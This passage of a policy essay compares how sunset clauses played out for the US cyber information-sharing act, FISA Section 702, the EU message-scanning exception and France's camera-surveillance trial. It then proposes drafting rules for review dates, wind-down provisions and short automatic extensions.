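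These counts end before the lapse, so they can't confirm or refute the claim. They also cover only one channel, the automated system, and CyberScoop reports that many industry groups consider the act's legal protections more important.

People who share threat information for a living described a milder effect. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange it, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share information. MeriTalk reported that the security company Halcyon said it would carry on as if the protections still applied. A former official told MeriTalk that there would be no immediate disruption, but companies with new information would have to discuss the risk with their lawyers.

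I think the lapse probably had little effect on companies that already shared information. The greater harm is likely to be that other companies never joined. Companies could rely on the act for nearly ten years, but Congress has since extended it for 11 weeks, then 34, then 10. Such short extensions are a poor basis for building a new sharing system, especially one that needs approval from a cautious legal department.

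The act also contained a wind-down rule, which sets what happens to existing rights and duties when a law ends. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's official publications site, the act's protections still cover anything companies did or shared under it before it expired. For example, a company that reported an attack in August 2025 did not become open to a lawsuit over that report in October.

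Lawyers have had more trouble with information that companies shared during the gap. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. But Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), citing official guidance, lists both lapses as periods without protection. Congress simply replaced the old expiry date with a later one, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. The act now reads as if it had been in force continuously since 2015, which supports Wiley's view. One of Peters's bills would have been safer because it explicitly restored the protections retroactively. Even with retroactive protection, a company deciding whether to share information in October 2025 could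 not have known what Congress would do in February.

Congress had asked for evidence on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, but much of it came late. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by the congressional audit body, found that the act had helped information sharing. It appeared less than three months before the act first expired. The homeland security inspector general's report came out four days before that expiry. The last of the act's required joint reviews, Commerce Department OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), came out on 18 December, 11 weeks after the expiry.

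CRS notes that the act does not specifically address AI, and that its definitions leave out industrial control systems and home routers, which attackers now target. Daniel would like the definitions to cover "distillation attacks", in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. He thinks the existing wording could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from revision. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, wanted Congress to use the renewal to modernise the act, but Congress has so far changed only the expiry date.

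### Section 702 and the court's extra nine months

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up the messages of Americans who communicate with those foreigners. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected material for information about an American.

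Congress passed the law in 2008 and has renewed it several times. In April 2024, an amendment to add a warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The House then passed a two-year renewal by 273 votes to 147, and the Senate followed by 60 to 34. Supporters of reform and the intelligence agencies both gained something from the deadline, because the renewal tightened the rules on FBI searches but also widened the range of companies that the government could order to help.

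Because of the shorter term, the law came up for renewal again in April 2026. After a late-night standoff, Congress extended it by only ten days. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) credits the short extension to members of both parties who were holding out for a warrant requirement. The article was written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports such a requirement. A further extension moved the deadline to 12 June.

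The dispute then became tied to a presidential appointment. Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that a last attempt at a temporary extension failed in the House. Members of both parties helped defeat it, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 lapsed that night for the first time.

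Very little changed at once, because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out, even if the law itself has expired. The current approval runs into March 2027. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies must still hand over communications. Some lawmakers feared that a company might refuse and go to court, interrupting the flow of intelligence while judges considered the case. People on both sides of the surveillance debate expected such a challenge to fail.

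McDaniel reports that officials credit Section 702 with supplying material for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. That figure doesn't measure how much of the material officials could get in other ways, but it gives some idea of the harm a sudden stop could do. The court's approval has prevented a sudden stop, but it has also let members miss the deadline without seeing any immediate harm, and the March 2027 deadline is more serious.

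### How the EU revived message scanning

EU privacy law generally stops messaging services from examining private communications. From 2021, a temporary exception let them voluntarily look for child sexual abuse material and report it. Legislators meant the exception to last until they agreed on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. They had not agreed by 2024, so they extended the exception to 3 April 2026. They did not agree on a second extension in time, and the exception lapsed.

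By July the proposal had reached its second reading in the European Parliament, and the Council had adopted a text reviving the exception. On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject the Council's text and 276 voted against rejecting it, but the motion to reject it failed.

The explanation is that Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast at first reading, but at second reading it can reject or amend the Council's text only with a majority of all its members, which was 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

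| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to reject the text | More than the votes against rejection | 360 |
| Effect of a 314–276 vote for rejection | Parliament rejects the text | The text survives, because opponents are 46 votes short |
| Effect if Parliament does nothing | The proposal waits | The Council's text becomes law after a deadline |

Nearly 130 members abstained or did not vote, which in effect helped the Council under the second-reading rule. The procedure favoured the law's supporters here, although a sunset clause usually favours a law's opponents.

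Opponents of scanning did better with amendments. Members reached the 360 votes needed to exclude any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". Such encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The Council accepted the change, and on 23 July EU countries adopted the exception until 2028, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports. The change exempts services such as WhatsApp and Signal.

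The exclusion probably makes little difference to current scanning, because a company can't read encrypted messages as they pass through its servers. It matters mainly for the future, since a company could scan a message on the user's phone before encrypting it. The words "will be" appear to exclude such scanning from the exception.

The gap lasted about 16 weeks, and its effects may resemble those of an earlier one. In December 2020, a change in EU law brought messaging services under the privacy rules before the first exception was ready, and Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. The US centre that receives companies' reports of child abuse material recorded a 58% fall in reports from the EU over the next 18 weeks.

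That is much better evidence than the 70% claim about cyber threats, because a named organisation counted the reports and we know which large company had stopped. But the number of reports is not the number of victims, because the same image is sometimes reported many times and some reports turn out to be mistaken. The 2020 figure also can't simply be applied to 2026, when more messages were encrypted and companies may have reacted differently.

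Repeated expiry dates have not produced a satisfactory review either. In its 2023 report on the exception, the Commission could not determine whether the benefits of scanning justified the intrusion on privacy, because companies' data was too incomplete. Legislators still extended the exception in 2024. Better reporting by companies would have made the 2026 dispute easier to settle, although the members who object on principle to scanning private messages would not have changed their votes.

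### France's camera trial

France passed a law in 2023 that let police and transport operators test algorithmic video surveillance, software that examines camera footage and alerts staff to possible danger. The National Assembly approved the bill, which dealt mainly with the 2024 Olympics, by 400 votes to 73. The software could look for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, fires, crowd surges and people entering closed areas. The law did not allow facial recognition. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

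An independent committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, evaluated the trial and reported in January 2025. It found that the software's performance varied a lot with the task and the place. The software was fairly good at detecting people who entered a closed area or walked the wrong way, particularly in enclosed spaces such as metro stations. It was poor at counting people in dense crowds and often misidentified street furniture as abandoned objects. Of the 270 alerts about abandoned objects that the national railway received, 62% were false alarms and only 21 were useful to staff.

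This was the most thorough review of the four, and it came closest to the idea of an experimental law. But Parliament had less than three months to use the report's findings. In September 2024, before the committee had finished, the Paris police chief had also spoken in favour of continuing the trial.

The government then tried to extend the trial to March 2027 by adding a clause to a bill on transport security. Parliament agreed, but on 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which checks whether French laws are constitutional, struck out the clause because it had too little connection with the original bill. The trial had already expired. In early 2026, a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until 31 December 2027.

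The gap of about a year probably did little harm, because police kept their ordinary cameras and the software had been unreliable at several of the most important tasks. More testing could still be worthwhile for crowd safety, or if the software has improved. The evaluation gave good reasons to drop the weakest uses, but legislators mainly extended the expiry date.

### What the deadlines achieved

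| Law | Review before expiry | Change won | Length of gap | What softened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber act | Two official reports in the last three months | New dates only | Six weeks, then three days | Protection for earlier sharing |
| Section 702 | Long debate over FBI searches | Limits on searches in 2024; none before the 2026 lapse | Lapsed in June 2026 | Court approval into March 2027 |
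| EU message scanning | Commission reports with incomplete data | Exclusion of encrypted messages | About 16 weeks | Nothing comparable |
| French camera trial | Independent evaluation | Mainly a new date | About a year | Ordinary cameras still available |

Expiry led to a serious evaluation only in France, where the 2023 law required one. Elsewhere, the deadline made legislators argue about the law, but they did not necessarily examine how it had worked. Even in France, the findings had less influence than one might hope.

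The deadlines did produce two reforms. In 2024, Congress accepted new limits on FBI searches because it would otherwise have lost Section 702. In 2026, the Council accepted the exclusion of encrypted messages, probably because another round of negotiation would have prolonged the gap. Both reforms concerned the expiring law itself and had considerable support among elected members.

The same leverage was much less useful when people used it to pursue other issues. Paul's amendment would regulate how officials talk to social media companies, which has little to do with sharing the details of a cyberattack. The quarrel over Pulte was at least about who would supervise Section 702, but it did not help Congress decide when the FBI should need a warrant. An opponent may consider such a trade fair, since legislators often bargain across subjects, but it weakens the argument that an expiry date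 makes a legislature reconsider the law itself.

It also matters how many people it takes to use the deadline as leverage. In the EU, reformers needed half of Parliament, while in the US Senate one committee chair could hold up a long renewal that had broad support. The more easily a small group can block a renewal, the less reliably an expiry date tests whether the legislature still wants the law.

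The same could happen to an AI law. If Congress passed a law on auditing AI models that expired after three years, its renewal could depend on an argument over an unrelated appointment or a government shutdown. Drafters can't prevent such arguments, but they can make a lapse less likely and limit the damage if one occurs.

### An early review

The US joint inspectors' report and the French evaluation both came too late for legislators to make full use of them. The earlier sample clause for an AI audit law would avoid this by requiring a report 15 months before expiry.

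An early review has less evidence. If the French law had required a report 15 months before the trial ended, the committee would have had to write it in December 2023, before the Olympics. A short trial therefore needs a different solution, such as a later expiry date, with testing limited to the first part of the term. For a law that lasts five or ten years, an early main report and a brief update near the end should be enough.

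The report may also go unused. Legislators could at least require the responsible committee to hold a public hearing on it within three months. This would make members discuss the evidence before the last week, though it would not settle a dispute like the one over encryption.

### A date away from the budget

The US cyber act was due to expire on 30 September, the last day of the federal financial year, when Congress is often fighting over government funding. Both of its lapses began with a shutdown. An expiry date in May would let members consider the law separately and would prevent a funding dispute from ending it by accident.

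The objection is that funding bills have also saved the act. Every extension since it first expired has come in a spending bill that members had to pass for other reasons. A standalone renewal might not have got past Paul. Section 702 shows that an expiry date in spring or early summer is no guarantee either.

The best compromise is probably an expiry date three or four months before the budget deadline. Members would first have to try to agree on the law's merits, and if they failed, supporters could still add an extension to the funding bill. The law would need some way to stay in force in the meantime, or the drafter would only have moved the lapse to the summer. The drafter should also consider elections, because if a law expires a few weeks after a new legislature meets, members will have barely chosen their committee chairs.

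### A wind-down rule

A wind-down rule can protect past actions or let a power continue after the law expires. The US cyber act protected what companies had done before it expired. Section 702 goes further by letting the government keep using its power, including for new collection, until the court's approval ends.

The first kind is hard to object to. Without it, people would hesitate to rely on a law in its last months, because they could lose its protection for things they had already done. An AI audit law should likewise continue to protect a developer after the law expires if the developer shared a confidential safety report while it was in force.

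The second kind needs more caution. It prevents a sudden loss of intelligence or, for an AI regulator, of supervision. But it also lets officials keep a power that the legislature has declined to renew, and it removes much of the pressure to reach a deal. Nine months is a long time for officials to keep such a power. They could also ask for a fresh approval just before expiry and gain almost a full year. A limit of, say, 60 days after expiry would allow an orderly handover without making the expiry date meaningless.

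The rule should suit whoever depends on the law. Companies taking part in a trial may need time to switch off a system safely, while people affected by the system may need their records kept so that they can complain later. Often, neither need requires keeping the whole law in force.

### A short automatic extension

An automatic extension keeps a law in force for a limited period if legislators miss the deadline. A single 90-day extension would have had quite different effects in these four cases.

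| Lapse | Effect of a 90-day extension, if nothing else had changed |
|---|---|
| US cyber act, 2025 | No gap before the November revival |
| US cyber act, 2026 | No gap, if the extension was available again after a renewal |
| Section 702 | Little practical effect, because collection continued anyway |
| EU message scanning | Gap of about three weeks instead of 16 |
| French camera trial | Three more months of testing, then a long gap |

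This makes the extension look better than it would be in practice. Legislators who know they have another 90 days may start negotiating later. Repeated extensions would also defeat the purpose of an expiry date. Quandt, whose study of US sunset laws found large economic gains, opposes all automatic extensions.

Limiting when the extension applies would answer part of that objection. It could apply only if one chamber had already voted to renew the law, which would show that the legislature was close to a decision. In the EU, the condition could be that Parliament and the Council had both adopted negotiating positions. A chamber might pass a token bill to gain time, but it could do so only once.

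The United States would need a different trigger, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber cannot change people's legal rights by itself. Congress could use an event that does not depend on one chamber's vote, such as a lapse in government funding. The cyber act could have continued through any such lapse and for 30 days afterwards, up to a total of 90 days. That would have covered both of the act's gaps, but still let it expire if Congress had deliberately chosen not to renew it.

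For a country whose constitution allows the first kind of trigger, a drafter could combine the rules like this:

> 1. Part 3 expires on 31 May 2032. The regulator must publish a report on how Part 3 has worked by 28 February 2031.
>
> 2. If one chamber has passed a renewal bill by the expiry date, Part 3 continues for 90 days. This extension applies only once.
>
> 3. When Part 3 ends, everyone keeps its protection for what they did or shared while it was in force.
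>
> 4. An order made under Part 3 ends no later than 60 days after Part 3 does, and nobody may extend the order or make a new one during those 60 days.

With these dates, the law could continue without a full renewal until 29 August 2032 at the latest, and an existing order could last until 28 October. Critics may reasonably think even that is too long for a surveillance power. In that case, legislators could keep the protection for past conduct and leave out paragraphs 2 and 4, so that the power ends on the date they originally agreed.
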